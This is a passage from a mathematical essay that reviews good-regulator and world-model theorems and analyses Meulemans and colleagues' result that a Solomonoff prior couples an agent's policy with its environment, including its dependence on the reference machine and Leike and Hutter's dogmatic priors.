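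This principle is precise, but weaker than Conant and Ashby's slogan suggests. The controller has to copy the source of the signals, but not the plant. An integrator reproduces the rule "stay constant" without any information about which constant it will meet. Nonlinear versions need further conditions, and no equally strong theorem covers nonlinear systems in general. The principle also assumes perfect regulation, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary on/off thermostat, which lets the temperature cycle within a band.

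### Ruffini's theorem

Ruffini drops linearity and perfection, and he replaces the idea of a copy with algorithmic mutual information. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, the world W and the regulator R are two deterministic programs that exchange signals for N steps. The world's output over those steps is a readout of N bits. Each of the two is identical with its shortest program, and every complexity below takes N as given. In Ruffini's sense, the regulator contains a model of the world if I(W:R) is positive. (He writes M for this quantity.)

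He compares two runs. With the regulator on, the readout is x, with complexity a. With the regulator off, the world receives only zeros, and the readout is y, with complexity b. The gap between them is

Δ = K(y) − K(x) = b − a,

and R counts as a good regulator if Δ is positive. A thermostat qualifies if the temperature record is easier to compress with the thermostat on than with it off. The theorem limits the probability of any particular pair of programs, given the regulated readout:

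P((W,R) | x) ≤ C · 2^I(W:R) · 2^−Δ,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on W, R or x. The proof is short.

1. Before any observation, the pair has a weight of about 2^−K(W,R). By the coding theorem, all the programs that print x have a total weight of about 2^−a. Bayes' rule divides the first by the second, so the pair's probability given x is about 2^(a − K(W,R)).
2. By the definition of mutual information, K(W,R) = K(W) + K(R) − I(W:R).
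3. A short program can run W on an input of zeros and print y. So K(W) is at least b, up to a constant.
4. The exponent in step 1 is therefore at most I(W:R) − Δ − K(R), plus a constant. Since K(R) is never negative, we can drop it.

According to Ruffini, a gap of Δ bits reduces a pair's probability by a factor of 2^Δ unless the two programs share structure, and each shared bit offsets a factor of two. He concludes that when the gap is large, the regulator is exponentially unlikely to share little with its world.

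Dropping K(R) in the last step is valid, but it makes the bound look more informative than it is. Ruffini also gives the sharper version, which keeps K(R), but he omits the term to focus on the other two quantities. I(W:R) can't exceed K(R) by more than a constant, so in the sharper version shared information can do no more than offset the penalty for the regulator's own complexity, up to a constant factor. Every pair therefore has a probability of at most a constant times 2^−Δ, however much its two programs share.

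Suppose that W takes 1,000 bits to describe. Adding a 20-bit regulator unrelated to W makes a pair of 1,020 bits, and so does adding a 500-bit regulator that a 20-bit program can compute from W. The two pairs are equally probable, although the first regulator shares nothing with the world and the second shares 480 bits. The prior favours the second regulator over a 500-bit regulator unrelated to W, so the theorem supports a preference for shared structure among regulators of equal complexity. Ruffini acknowledges that the inference works when K(W) and K(R) are fixed. He adds that the gap can replace this condition because it forces K(W) to be high, but the gap puts no lower limit on K(R).

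The paper appeared in the journal *Entropy* in February 2026, with the same theorem and proof as Ruffini's preprint of October 2025. Ruffini is more explicit about scope in the journal version, explaining that the theorem provides no method for designing a controller and that applications need a computable substitute for K. Someone who looks for agents in a biological or social system must also first draw a boundary between the regulator and the world. Ruffini proposes trying many boundaries and picking out the subsystems with the largest gap.

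### A world with an off switch

Suppose a world contains a string z of N incompressible bits. It prints N zeros when its input is 1, and z otherwise. The regulator always sends 1. With the regulator on, the readout is N zeros, which has almost no complexity given N. With the regulator off, the readout is z, so Δ is about N. The regulator is about as simple as a program can be, and the information it shares with the world can't exceed its own complexity. At most, it reflects the fact that an input of 1, rather than 0, makes this world print zeros.

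This doesn't contradict the theorem. The pair (W,R) has a complexity of about N, so its probability given x is about 2^−N, as the bound requires. Many simple worlds also print only zeros, and x gives no evidence of z. The pair is improbable because its world is complex, regardless of how much information the regulator shares with it. Ruffini points out that the probability in his theorem is conditional on the regulated readout alone. The other run is used only for the lower bound on K(W).

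Someone who had seen both readouts would assess the pair differently. Any explanation of both readouts has to account for the N incompressible bits of z, and the world with the switch does so with a small, fixed amount of extra code. The pair's probability given x and y is roughly 2^(K(x,y) − K(W,R)), which doesn't shrink as N grows.

A second world also contains z. At each step it prints 0 if its input equals the next bit of z, and 1 if it differs. To produce a readout of zeros, a regulator must send z, so it shares about N bits with this world. If the input is all zeros, the readout is z. Both worlds thus give N zeros with the regulator on and z with it off, yet the first regulator shares almost nothing with its world and the second shares about N bits. So no calculation from the two readouts, including Δ, can determine how much a regulator shares with its world. We would at least have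 to look at the signals the regulator sends.

The practical test that Ruffini proposes has the same problem. The test is to record both readouts, compress them with the same program and take the difference in length as evidence of model content. Stopping a lamp's flicker by turning the lamp off would score very well, even though it requires no model of the flicker.

### From one pair to all pairs

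Ruffini also states a stronger result about the total probability of all pairs that share little:

P(I(W:R) ≤ Δ − k | x, K(y) = b) ≤ C′ · 2^−k,

where C′ again depends only on the machine and the fixed code that runs the two programs together. This is the tail bound behind the phrase "exponentially unlikely". He presents it as a consequence of the bound on single pairs, but it doesn't follow. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket is unlikely to win, and it is nonetheless certain that some ticket will. A bound on each pair limits the total only if there aren't too many pairs.

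Each world with a switch has a tiny weight, but there are so many of them that their total weight is far larger. Let N be 1,000, and suppose that the code for the switch and the regulator takes 50 bits beyond the 1,000 bits of z. A pair with an incompressible z then has a weight of about 2^−1050. Nearly all of the 2^1000 possible strings z are incompressible, so the pairs have a total weight of about 2^−50. Since all the explanations of x have a total weight of at most 1, the probability of a world with a switch, given a readout of zeros, is at least about 2^−50.

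If each of these regulators shares at most 20 bits with its world and Δ is about 1,000, the shortfall is k = 980 bits, so the tail bound allows a total probability of C′ · 2^−980. The bound can hold only if C′ is at least about 2^930. For longer readouts, C′ would have to be even larger, although it is supposed to be a constant.

The tail bound still fails after conditioning on the complexity of the unregulated readout. All the pairs with a given unregulated readout y have a combined weight of at most about 2^−K(y), and the pair with a switch that prints y accounts for a fixed fraction of that, about 2^−50 in the example. Worlds with switches therefore keep a fixed share of the probability for every value of b, while the claimed bound shrinks towards zero.

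The paper comes close to this problem in its appendices, where Ruffini concedes that comparing one run with the regulator on and one with it off doesn't prove that I(W:R) is positive. In one example, the world multiplies its output by the regulator's signal, so a regulator that sends zeros silences it without any information about the rest of its workings. In another, the world prints zeros if the first Δ signals are all 0, and an incompressible string otherwise. But the null regulator also sends zeros, so both worlds are just as silent with the regulator off, and there is no gap. If we change the silencing signal from 0 to 1, the second example becomes a version of the off switch, with a gap of about N.

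Ruffini treats such cases as simplification by chance and shows that it is rare in one class of worlds. If each possible stream of signals leads to a different readout, then a regulator with random, unrelated signals simplifies the readout by Δ bits with probability at most about 2^(1−Δ). This class includes the world that compares its input with z but not the world with the switch, whose regulator doesn't depend on chance because "always send 1" is one of the shortest programs. According to the appendices, these caveats motivate the probabilistic theorem. The appendices don't discuss how many pairs the theorem has to cover, and the journal version repeats the tail bound unchanged.

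The argument still holds in part when we can work out the regulator R from the world W and the readout x. In that case, K(x) is at least K(R) − I(W:R), up to a small correction, so a complex regulator that produces a simple readout must share most of its complexity with the world. A regulator needs this information when it has to cancel the details of a disturbance, but it needs hardly any if the world contains a simple switch that achieves the same result.

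### Models that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem about every good regulator by changing what it means to have a model. Their agent and environment are deterministic machines. At each step the agent's state determines its action, the environment responds with a new state and a sensor value, and the sensor value updates the agent's state. An observer chooses a "good set" of joint states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 21 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty, closed collection of joint states, meaning one that the two machines never leave once they are in it.

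For example, a thermostat with two states, "heat" and "rest", might control a room that gains a degree per step when heated and loses one otherwise. The thermostat switches to "rest" when it senses 21 degrees and to "heat" when it senses 19. Thermostat and room then cycle through (heat, 19), (heat, 20), (rest, 21) and (rest, 20), and these four joint states are a closed collection. The belief for each thermostat state is the set of temperatures that occur with it. The belief for "heat" is that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and the belief for "rest" is that it is at 20 or 21.

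The thermostat's beliefs change in a reasonable way. A perfect reasoner who starts with "19 or 20", heats the room and senses 20 would conclude that the room is at 20. The thermostat stays in "heat", with the belief "19 or 20", which is vaguer but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting and prove that a collection of joint states is closed exactly when the beliefs derived from it update consistently in this sense. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment and acting so that, according to those beliefs, its goal stays satisfied. Even when the good set concerns the agent's own condition, such as an animal's body temperature, the model is still a model of the environment.

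The proof is valid for all good regulators because "having a model" is such a weak requirement. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and so one unchanging belief, that the door is somewhere in the closed collection. The regulator that always sends 1 also has one state and a belief that never changes. Under the theorem, an observer can attribute to it a model of its entire world, including all N bits of z, but those bits are in the observer's description, not in the regulator.

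Virgo and colleagues accept that such models are trivial and argue that any theorem of this kind has to allow them. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They don't offer a measure of where a given system lies between the two, which we would need to derive an amount of shared information from their theorem.

### Models recovered from behaviour

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by requiring more than one kind of success. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. They define a world model as an approximation of all these probabilities with a known limit on the error. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice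 between several such sequences. The depth of a sequence is the number of subgoals in it.

The agent must be competent at all goals up to depth n. Its chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy then determines every transition probability with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

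The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose we want to know how often action a in state s leads to s′. We give the agent a goal with two ways to succeed, and its first action commits it to one of them. If it starts with "left", it must then take action a in state s 100 times and arrive in s′ at most k times. If it starts with "right", it must do the same but arrive in s′ more than k times. The agent can't change the probability, so a competent agent picks the option more likely to succeed. We repeat this with increasing k until the agent switches from "right" to "left". If it switches at k = 30, the probability is about 0.3.

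For a perfect agent and goals of depth 101, the error on a probability of 0.3 is at most 0.065. For a probability of 0.001, the maximum error is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so an agent can be competent without knowing about rare events. The maximum error shrinks as the depth grows, even for agents that fail often. The proof requires the agent to be competent at only a small subset of the goals.

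Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed low. This suggests that the result may extend to agents that are competent only on average, though the environment was very small.

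We can restate the result in terms of shared information. A fixed algorithm computes the table of transition probabilities from the policy, so by Levin's conservation law the policy must have at least as much information about the environment as the table has, up to a constant. If a short rule generates all the probabilities, the table contains little algorithmic information, and this lower bound on the policy's information is small.

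The variety of goals is essential. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the very next state, its policy may reveal nothing about the probabilities. Their theorem doesn't apply to a regulator with a single goal either, so the regulator that always sends 1 is no counterexample. It would fail if asked to make its world print z for ten steps and then zeros for ten.

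*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, so the theorem also covers agents that choose at random and environments that the agent observes only in part. For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate. Both versions of the theorem prove that the agent's policy contains information about the environment, but an agent could have this information without ever using it to plan.

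The term "world model" has no settled meaning even outside this debate. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply it to predictors of an environment's dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. The five theorems also differ in what "world model" means, and the regulator that always sends 1 makes the differences easy to see.

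| Theorem | What "model" means | The regulator that always sends 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | A function from the system's states to the regulator's actions | Has one, a constant function |
| Internal model principle | A part of the controller that reproduces the dynamics of the signal source | Not covered, because its world isn't linear |
| Ruffini | Positive algorithmic mutual information with the world | Shares a few bits at most |
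| Virgo and colleagues | Beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute to the agent | Has one, with a single belief that never changes |
| Richens and colleagues | Approximate transition probabilities that an algorithm can compute from the policy | Not covered, because it has only one goal |

### Tracking a symmetric world

Ruffini's theorem belongs to a larger project on what he calls algorithmic agents, which are systems that persist by using compressed models of their world, an objective and a planner. *Structured Dynamics in the Algorithmic Agent* (2025), written with Francesca Castaldo and Jakub Vohryzek, examines how a world's regularities constrain an agent that tracks it. It describes these regularities as symmetries, meaning changes that leave the rules the same. It models the agent as a neural network and argues that the network must mirror the symmetries of the world that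 generates its data in order to track that data.

For example, suppose a pointer moves around a dial by 10 degrees per step. This rule has a symmetry, because turning the pointer by some angle and then letting it step gives the same position as letting it step and then turning it by the same angle. Now suppose a tracker has exactly one internal state for each pointer position and is always in the matching state. Whenever the pointer steps, the tracker has to move to the state for the new position.

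Suppose F is the pointer's step, g is a turn of the dial, and h maps the tracker's states to positions. While it tracks the pointer, the tracker's step is h⁻¹Fh, which converts its state to a position, applies the pointer's step, and converts back. The turn g has a counterpart inside the tracker, h⁻¹gh. Since F and g give the same result in either order, so do their counterparts. The tracker's dynamics therefore have the same symmetry as the world's. If some of the tracker's internal state doesn't affect how it follows the pointer, this argument applies only to the rest.

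The symmetry alone is a small amount of shared structure. A pointer that moves 25 degrees per step has the same symmetry, so the symmetry doesn't determine the speed. The constraint also applies only while the tracker is following the pointer. A screen that shows a live picture of the dial meets the constraint perfectly, but the picture stops moving when someone covers the camera. To keep going round without a signal, a tracker must contain the rule "10 degrees per step".

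## Why a simplicity prior over universes links the agent to its environment

Meulemans and colleagues argue from a simplicity prior. Their argument is about beliefs and does not depend on a shared past or on success at a task. We therefore need to define what it means for beliefs about two things to be linked, and then explain why a preference for short programs would link them.

### Splitting a universe in two

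Any policy π and any environment ν form a universe λ when they take turns. Conversely, λ splits into a policy and an environment in only one way if it has full support, meaning that it gives every finite history a positive probability. Without full support, λ may not determine which environment the agent is in. For example, if an agent never presses a red button, a universe in which the button rings a bell produces exactly the same histories as one in which it starts a fire. If the agent presses the button with any positive probability, the two universes differ. Everything below assumes full support.

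A prior w over universes is therefore also a joint prior over pairs of a policy and an environment. The weight of a policy, w(π), is the total weight of all the universes with that policy, and w(ν) is the total weight of all the universes with that environment. The prior is decoupled if

w(λ) = w(π)·w(ν)

for every universe λ, and coupled otherwise.

Coupling makes an embedded agent behave differently from a decoupled one. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a decoupled prior, the agent's beliefs split into two independent sets. Its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its percepts change only its beliefs about the environment. If it plans optimally, it acts exactly as a decoupled agent with the same beliefs about environments would.

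The degree of functional similarity, S, measures how far the weight of one universe departs from independence:

S(λ, w) = log2 [ w(λ) / (w(π)·w(ν)) ]

If S is 10 bits, the universe has about a thousand times the weight it would have if its policy and environment were independent. If S is negative, it has less. The average of S, with each universe counted in proportion to its weight, is the Shannon mutual information between the policy and the environment. This average can't be negative, and it is zero only for a decoupled prior.

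### Four universes

Suppose an agent is about to play several rounds of a game against one other player. Each is either a cooperator, who cooperates with 99 per cent probability in every round, or a defector, who defects with the same probability. The other player is part of the agent's environment, so there are two possible policies, two possible environments and four possible universes. Here is one possible prior over the four universes.

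| Agent | Other player | Weight | w(π)·w(ν) | S in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Cooperator | Defector | 0.1 | 0.25 | −1.32 |
| Defector | Cooperator | 0.1 | 0.25 | −1.32 |
| Defector | Defector | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

Each policy and each environment has a total weight of 0.5, so the product of the two weights is always 0.25. The average of S is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.28 bits.

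Now the agent cooperates on its first move. Before seeing the other player's move, it is 99 per cent sure that it is itself a cooperator, and its probability that the other player is one too has risen from 50 to about 79 per cent. That probability would have stayed at 50 per cent if every universe had a prior weight of 0.25.

Functional similarity, S, depends as much on the agent's prior as on the two players. An agent that is certain that both players are cooperators gives that universe a weight of 1, so S = log2(1) = 0. S is zero even though the players are as alike as they could be, because the agent has nothing left to learn about one from the other.

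We can also swap the weights in the table, so that each matching universe gets 0.1 and each mismatched one gets 0.4. The average of S is still 0.28 bits, but now the mismatched universes have the positive values, and an agent that finds itself cooperating will expect the other player to defect. Meulemans and colleagues concede in a footnote that S mainly measures how strongly a prior couples a policy to an environment, and that the coupling could be arbitrary. They keep the name because they are interested in priors where the coupling comes from beliefs about similarity.

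S is also at most −log2 w(π) and at most −log2 w(ν), because a universe can't weigh more than its policy or its environment does. In the example, this limits S to 1 bit. S can be large only if the policy and the environment are both improbable, which under a simplicity prior means that both are complex.

### Reusing code

We chose the weights in the table by hand. Meulemans and colleagues take theirs from the Solomonoff prior, so the weight of a universe is the total weight of all the machines that generate it. They then keep only the fully supported universes and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

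For an informal reading, we can replace each total with its largest term. Let K(λ) be the complexity of the simplest machine that generates λ, K(π) that of the simplest machine for any universe with policy π, and K(ν) that of the simplest machine for any universe with environment ν. Then

S ≈ K(π) + K(ν) − K(λ) + log2 C,

where C is the total weight of the fully supported universes before rescaling. It is the same number for every universe, so its logarithm is a fixed offset. The other terms have the same form as algorithmic mutual information. Defining K(π) through a whole universe makes little difference, because a machine can supply a trivial environment, such as one with purely random percepts, at a small fixed cost.

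Suppose an agent's policy consists of a 10,000-bit subroutine for predicting how others will behave and 500 bits of other code. Another player in its environment uses a subroutine of the same length, and the rest of the environment takes 1,000 bits. A further 50 bits make the policy and the environment take turns. Suppose also that the subroutines are incompressible, that the other pieces of code have nothing in common, and that each player's behaviour reveals what its subroutine does. The figures below are in bits and leave out the fixed offset.

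| | Same subroutine | Unrelated subroutines |
|---|---|---|
| K(π) | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| K(ν) | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| K(λ) | 11,550 | 21,550 |
| S | 9,950 | −50 |

The universe in which both players use the same subroutine has 2^10,000 times the weight of any one universe in which they use unrelated ones. That ratio doesn't make a match practically certain, because up to 2^10,000 other subroutines have the same length. Each belongs to a universe with a weight of 2^−21,550, so together these universes can weigh as much as 2^−11,550, the weight of the single universe with the shared subroutine. If the agent knows everything except which subroutine of this length the other player uses, it should therefore think the odds of a match are about even or better. Under a decoupled prior, the chance of a match would be about one in 2^10,000.

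An informal version of this argument appeared earlier on LessWrong, an online discussion forum. In it, two physical systems compute the same function. A model that describes each system separately in physical terms has to store the function twice, while a model that treats the function as a separate item stores it once and records that both systems depend on it. The post suggests that an agent with a simplicity prior might therefore come to see the two systems as linked through the function, without needing a special theory of such links.

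Storing the function only once does shorten the program. This argument supports the link between the two systems, but it doesn't show which kind of model the agent will have. If both systems descend from one ancestor, a purely physical program that simulates the ancestor also needs to store the function only once. The Solomonoff prior adds up the weights of all the programs that generate a universe, whether or not they list the function separately.

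### The theorem and its proof

Replacing a total with its largest term is legitimate for ordinary machines, up to a constant factor. Meulemans and colleagues also allow machines that consult an oracle, an idealised device that can answer questions no program can, and they don't know whether the approximation holds for every such device. Their Theorem 5.36 doesn't rely on it. The theorem applies to any finite sets of at least two actions and two percepts, and it holds whichever reference machine we choose. It has two parts:

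1. The Solomonoff prior is unboundedly coupled. This means that there are no positive constants C1 and C2 for which C1·w(π)·w(ν) ≤ w(λ) ≤ C2·w(π)·w(ν) in every fully supported universe.
2. For every number s, there are a fully supported policy and a fully supported environment with S greater than s.

The word "unboundedly" matters because complexities are defined only up to a constant. If S always stayed between, say, −5 and 5 bits, the coupling could be a by-product of the programming language.

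Only the upper limit on w(λ) fails. The lower limit holds because a fixed amount of code can combine any machine for the policy with any machine for the environment into a machine for the universe, so w(λ) is always at least a fixed fraction of w(π)·w(ν). Under the Solomonoff prior, an unrelated pair therefore loses at most a constant number of bits compared with that product, like the 50 in the example, while a related pair can gain any number.

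The proof builds a family of universes in which the agent and the environment follow the same rule.

1. Choose a computable function F that assigns 0 or 1 to every history. After a history with F = 1, the agent takes action a0 with probability 1/2 and action a1 with probability 1/4. After a history with F = 0, it does the reverse. The environment produces two percepts, e0 and e1, with the same probabilities and according to the same F. Any other actions and percepts share the remaining quarter. There are infinitely many functions F, and each gives a different universe.
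2. Take any machine M that generates a universe with this policy, whatever its environment. We can turn M into a machine for the matching universe from step 1. To choose an action after a history h, the new machine runs M from the beginning, with fresh random bits each time, until M happens to produce h. It then copies M's next action. Full support guarantees that h will turn up eventually. To choose a percept, the new machine repeats the whole procedure and translates a0 into e0 and a1 into e1.
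3. Suppose this takes c bits of code in addition to M. Every machine for the policy then has a counterpart for the matching universe with at least 2^−c times its weight, and different machines have different counterparts. Adding up all the machines gives w(λ) ≥ 2^−c·w(π). The same reasoning, starting from the environment, gives w(λ) ≥ 2^−d·w(ν) for another constant d.
4. We put both inequalities into the definition of S and get S ≥ −log2 w(λ) − c − d. The family contains infinitely many universes with a total weight of at most 1, so some of them have weights below any positive number we name. For those universes, S is as large as we like.

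The construction has a small gap when there are only two actions, because there are no others to receive the remaining quarter of the probability. The probabilities then have to be adjusted slightly, for example to 2/3 and 1/3 if there are also only two percepts. The rest of the proof still works.

The machine in step 2 has a short program but is very slow. No action has a probability above 1/2, so the machine needs on average at least 2^100 runs, which is more than 10^30, to reproduce a particular history of 100 turns and choose its next action. Its slowness doesn't affect the proof, which counts only program length.

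Meulemans and colleagues call the result "not too surprising", and its central idea is simple. Given a complete description of the agent, describing a world that works the same way takes only a little more code. They add that the proof can be adapted to other simplicity priors, provided a program's weight falls no faster than exponentially as its complexity grows.

### Templates and hidden subroutines

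In the universes used in the proof, the environment does little except imitate the agent. Real agents share parts of their code and use them for different purposes. To cover such cases, Meulemans and colleagues define an algorithmic structure, a program with empty slots for subroutines.

One of their examples is a program with a slot for a function f. The program starts with y = 0 and then, x times, replaces y with f(y + f(x)). When x = 2, the program outputs 8 if f adds 1 to its input and 400 if f squares it. The two completed programs have the same structure but very different outputs.

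A policy and an environment can have different templates and still contain the same subroutine. A farmer might use a rain-forecasting routine to decide when to sow, and an insurer in the farmer's environment might use the same routine to set premiums. Their actions differ, but a program that describes both of them needs to include the routine only once.

The routine has to affect the behaviour of both the agent and its environment. If the farmer runs the forecast and ignores it, then the shortest program for the farmer's policy leaves the forecast out, and the descriptions of the farmer and the environment have nothing to share. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the subroutines to be identifiable. Each slot must have a fixed program, the identifier, that can reproduce the behaviour of the subroutine in that slot by running the completed template on inputs the identifier selects.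 The same identifier must work for every subroutine that always halts.

In the easiest case, the template prints the subroutine's answer in its output, and the identifier reads it from there. A subroutine can also be identifiable when the template scrambles the input before passing it on. In another of the paper's examples, the template randomly flips some bits of its input. If it flips an even number of bits, it passes the result to subroutine A, and otherwise to subroutine B. It then prints the answer and a record of which bits it flipped.

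Suppose we want to know what A does with the input 1011. The identifier feeds random four-bit strings to the template until the record shows that an even number of flips turned the string into 1011. This happens once in 32 attempts on average, and the answer from that attempt is A's.

Theorem 5.42 generalises the earlier result to such templates. Suppose that a policy template and an environment template have the same number of slots, that both have identifiable subroutines, and that filling both with the same subroutines gives infinitely many fully supported universes. Then for every number s, some choice of subroutines gives a policy and an environment with S greater than s. The theorem requires infinitely many such universes because a finite set would have a largest S.

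The proof follows the same plan as before. Because of identifiability, we can start from any machine for the policy, recover the subroutines from its behaviour, and put them into the template for the environment, all with a fixed amount of extra code. The need for identifiability is also why the shared-subroutine example had to assume that each player's behaviour reveals what its subroutine does.

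### How much coupling there is

Both theorems prove that certain pairs exist, but neither gives their proportion among all pairs. If we draw a policy and an environment independently, according to w(π) and w(ν), a large S is rare. Every pair with S of at least s satisfies w(π)·w(ν) ≤ 2^−s·w(λ), and the weights w(λ) add up to at most 1, so the chance of drawing such a pair is at most 2^−s, which is less than one in a million for s = 20 bits.

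The average of S under the prior is not a useful guide to what is typical, because it is infinite. It must be positive, since the prior is coupled, and the inequalities in step 3 of the proof imply that it is infinite. Let F be 1 at step n and 0 at every other step. A program can specify n in about log2(n) + 2·log2(log2(n)) bits, so the universe for step n has a weight of at least about 1/(n·(log2 n)²), up to a constant factor. By step 4 of the proof, S is at least −log2 w(λ) minus a constant. For large n, the universe therefore contributes at least about 1/(n·log2 n) to the average, up to a constant factor. These contributions add up to infinity, and negative values elsewhere cannot cancel them, because S never falls below a fixed number.

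An average can be infinite even when the typical value is small. In a lottery where half the tickets pay £2, a quarter pay £4, an eighth pay £8, and so on, the average payout is infinite, but three out of four tickets pay £4 or less. Under the Solomonoff prior, too, the average is so large because of universes that are individually very improbable.

Even when S is large, the agent may give the matching environment very little probability. The ratio w(λ)/w(π) is the probability of the environment given the policy, so S compares that probability with the environment's weight when we know nothing about the policy. Suppose the extra code in step 2 takes 300 bits and the environment has a weight of 2^−10,000. An agent that knew its own policy exactly would give the matching environment a probability of at least 2^−300. S is then at least 9,700 bits, but the theorem guarantees the environment a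 probability of only about 10^−90. The agent still needs evidence to conclude that it is in such a world, though far less than it otherwise would.

S can also be large when the environment tends to do the opposite of what the agent does. If we translate a0 into e1 and a1 into e0 in step 2, we get such an environment from a program that is about as short, and the same proof gives it an arbitrarily large S. An agent with a Solomonoff prior therefore starts with coupled beliefs about both imitators and opposites, and any difference in their weights comes from a few bits of code. The agent needs experience, or a further argument about which worlds are likely, to favour the imitators.

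### Shared creation and convergent solutions

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons to think that similarity is common outside the mathematics. One is a common origin, which they call a shared creation process. The other is convergent solutions, where agents can independently develop analogous strategies because they face similar tasks.

They connect both to coupled beliefs through Reichenbach's principle of the common cause. The beliefs are coupled because the agent is uncertain about the cause. Suppose two AI systems come from the same base model, and one knows this but doesn't know whether the model was inclined to cooperate. Its own first move is then evidence about the model, and so about the other system. If it already knew everything about the model, it would learn nothing new from its move, just like the agent that was certain of its universe.

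The two sources can differ greatly in how large an S they allow. Two people who separately work out perfect play at noughts and crosses will play alike, but a short program can derive perfect play from the rules, so S is limited to a small number of bits. Two copies of a neural network whose training depended on millions of random choices can share far more, because no short program produces the trained network. Convergence can also lead to a large S when the task is complicated. For example, two species adapted to the same reef may both reflect many of its details.

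The theorems don't settle whether the actual universe contains agents that share much code. To find out, we have to look at genomes, software and how the agents came about.

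## How far the result depends on the description language

To count the code that an agent shares with its environment, we have to describe both in some language. The coupling theorem holds for every reference machine. But the figure of 9,950 bits for two players with the same subroutine depends on the machine we chose, and on another machine they share almost nothing.

### A machine with the subroutine built in

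We call the original machine U and the 10,000-bit subroutine g. We can build a second machine, V, that already has g in its memory. V reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 0, V runs the rest exactly as U would. If the bit is 1, V also accepts a short instruction that calls g. V can run any program for U with a 0 added to the front, so V is universal too. We assume using g on V takes 20 bits in all.

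The agent's policy then takes 500 bits for its own code plus 20 for the call, and the environment takes 1,000 plus 20. A single program for both saves 20 bits by including the call only once, but it needs another 50 to alternate between the policy and the environment.

Changing the machine can also create sharing. Suppose the agent uses g and the other player uses an unrelated subroutine h of the same length. Let z be a string that marks the positions where g and h differ. On a machine with z built in, a program that contains g can produce h by flipping the marked bits. But z doesn't help shorten g or h alone, because without the other it is just a random string.

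| | Both use g, on U | Both use g, with g built in | Unrelated g and h, on U | Unrelated g and h, with z built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K(π) | 10,500 | 520 | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| K(ν) | 11,000 | 1,020 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| K(λ) | 11,550 | 1,570 | 21,550 | 11,570 |
| S | 9,950 | −30 | −50 | 9,930 |

The figures are in bits and again leave out the fixed offset.

Each of these machines is a valid choice. Building a string into the machine has the same effect as conditioning on it, so with g built in, V measures what the players share beyond g. The amount shared depends on what we take as given, as it does when we compare two people's genomes.

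Fixing the machine doesn't remove every choice either. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), which compares ways to measure the complexity of concepts, points out that the invariance theorem only moves the arbitrary choice from the description language to the way the mind encodes objects. Similarly, we have to decide what counts as one action or one percept before we can describe an agent's policy.

### What the invariance theorem still guarantees

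All of this is consistent with the invariance theorem. A translator that runs V's programs on U has to contain g, so it is about 10,000 bits long, while a translator in the other direction needs only one bit. These lengths are the constants in the theorem, and the larger one exceeds the 9,950 bits we wanted to measure. Moving from U to V lowers each of the three complexities by 9,980 bits. Two of them are added in S and one is subtracted, so S also falls by 9,980 bits.

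The choice between U and V matters less for pairs that share more. Switching from U to V can lower K(π) and K(ν) by at most about 10,000 bits each and raise K(λ) by at most one bit, so S can fall by at most about 20,000 bits. Two players who share a million bits on U still share at least about 980,000 on V. Any machine has only a finite amount of code built in, and some pairs always share far more than that, so no change of machine eliminates coupling.

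The order in which we choose the machines and the data matters, though. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that if we fix two machines and let a single sequence grow, its complexities on the two machines, each divided by its length, converge. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the complexities can differ by any amount. A real agent and its environment are one fixed pair, so they fall under the second, less favourable case.

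The same holds for priors. The probabilities that two universal machines give to any string differ by at most a constant factor, but for U and V that factor is about 2^10,000. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a theory that predicts only what holds for every universal machine. That standard admits the result that a Solomonoff prior over universes is unboundedly coupled, but not the claim that these two players share 9,950 bits.

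### Bad universal priors

A predictor recovers from a poor choice of machine because it sees the true symbols whatever it predicts. If the translator is c bits long, the bound on the predictor's total log loss rises by at most c bits. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so it may never see the evidence that would correct its prior.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this difference to make AIXI behave badly. Their construction assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and starts with any computable policy, such as always doing nothing.

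1. Define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments for as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
2. Make a new prior that gives this environment a weight of 0.5 and the usual mixture a weight of 0.005. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so the new prior is universal.
3. While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same percepts, so no observation changes their relative weights. The agent remains 99 per cent sure that deviating would cost it all future reward.
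4. The expected reward from deviating is therefore below 0.01. The agent keeps to the policy as long as the policy promises more than that.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy predicts every third bit correctly. With the dogmatic prior, AIXI follows that policy and averages a reward of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem because the prospect of losing later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

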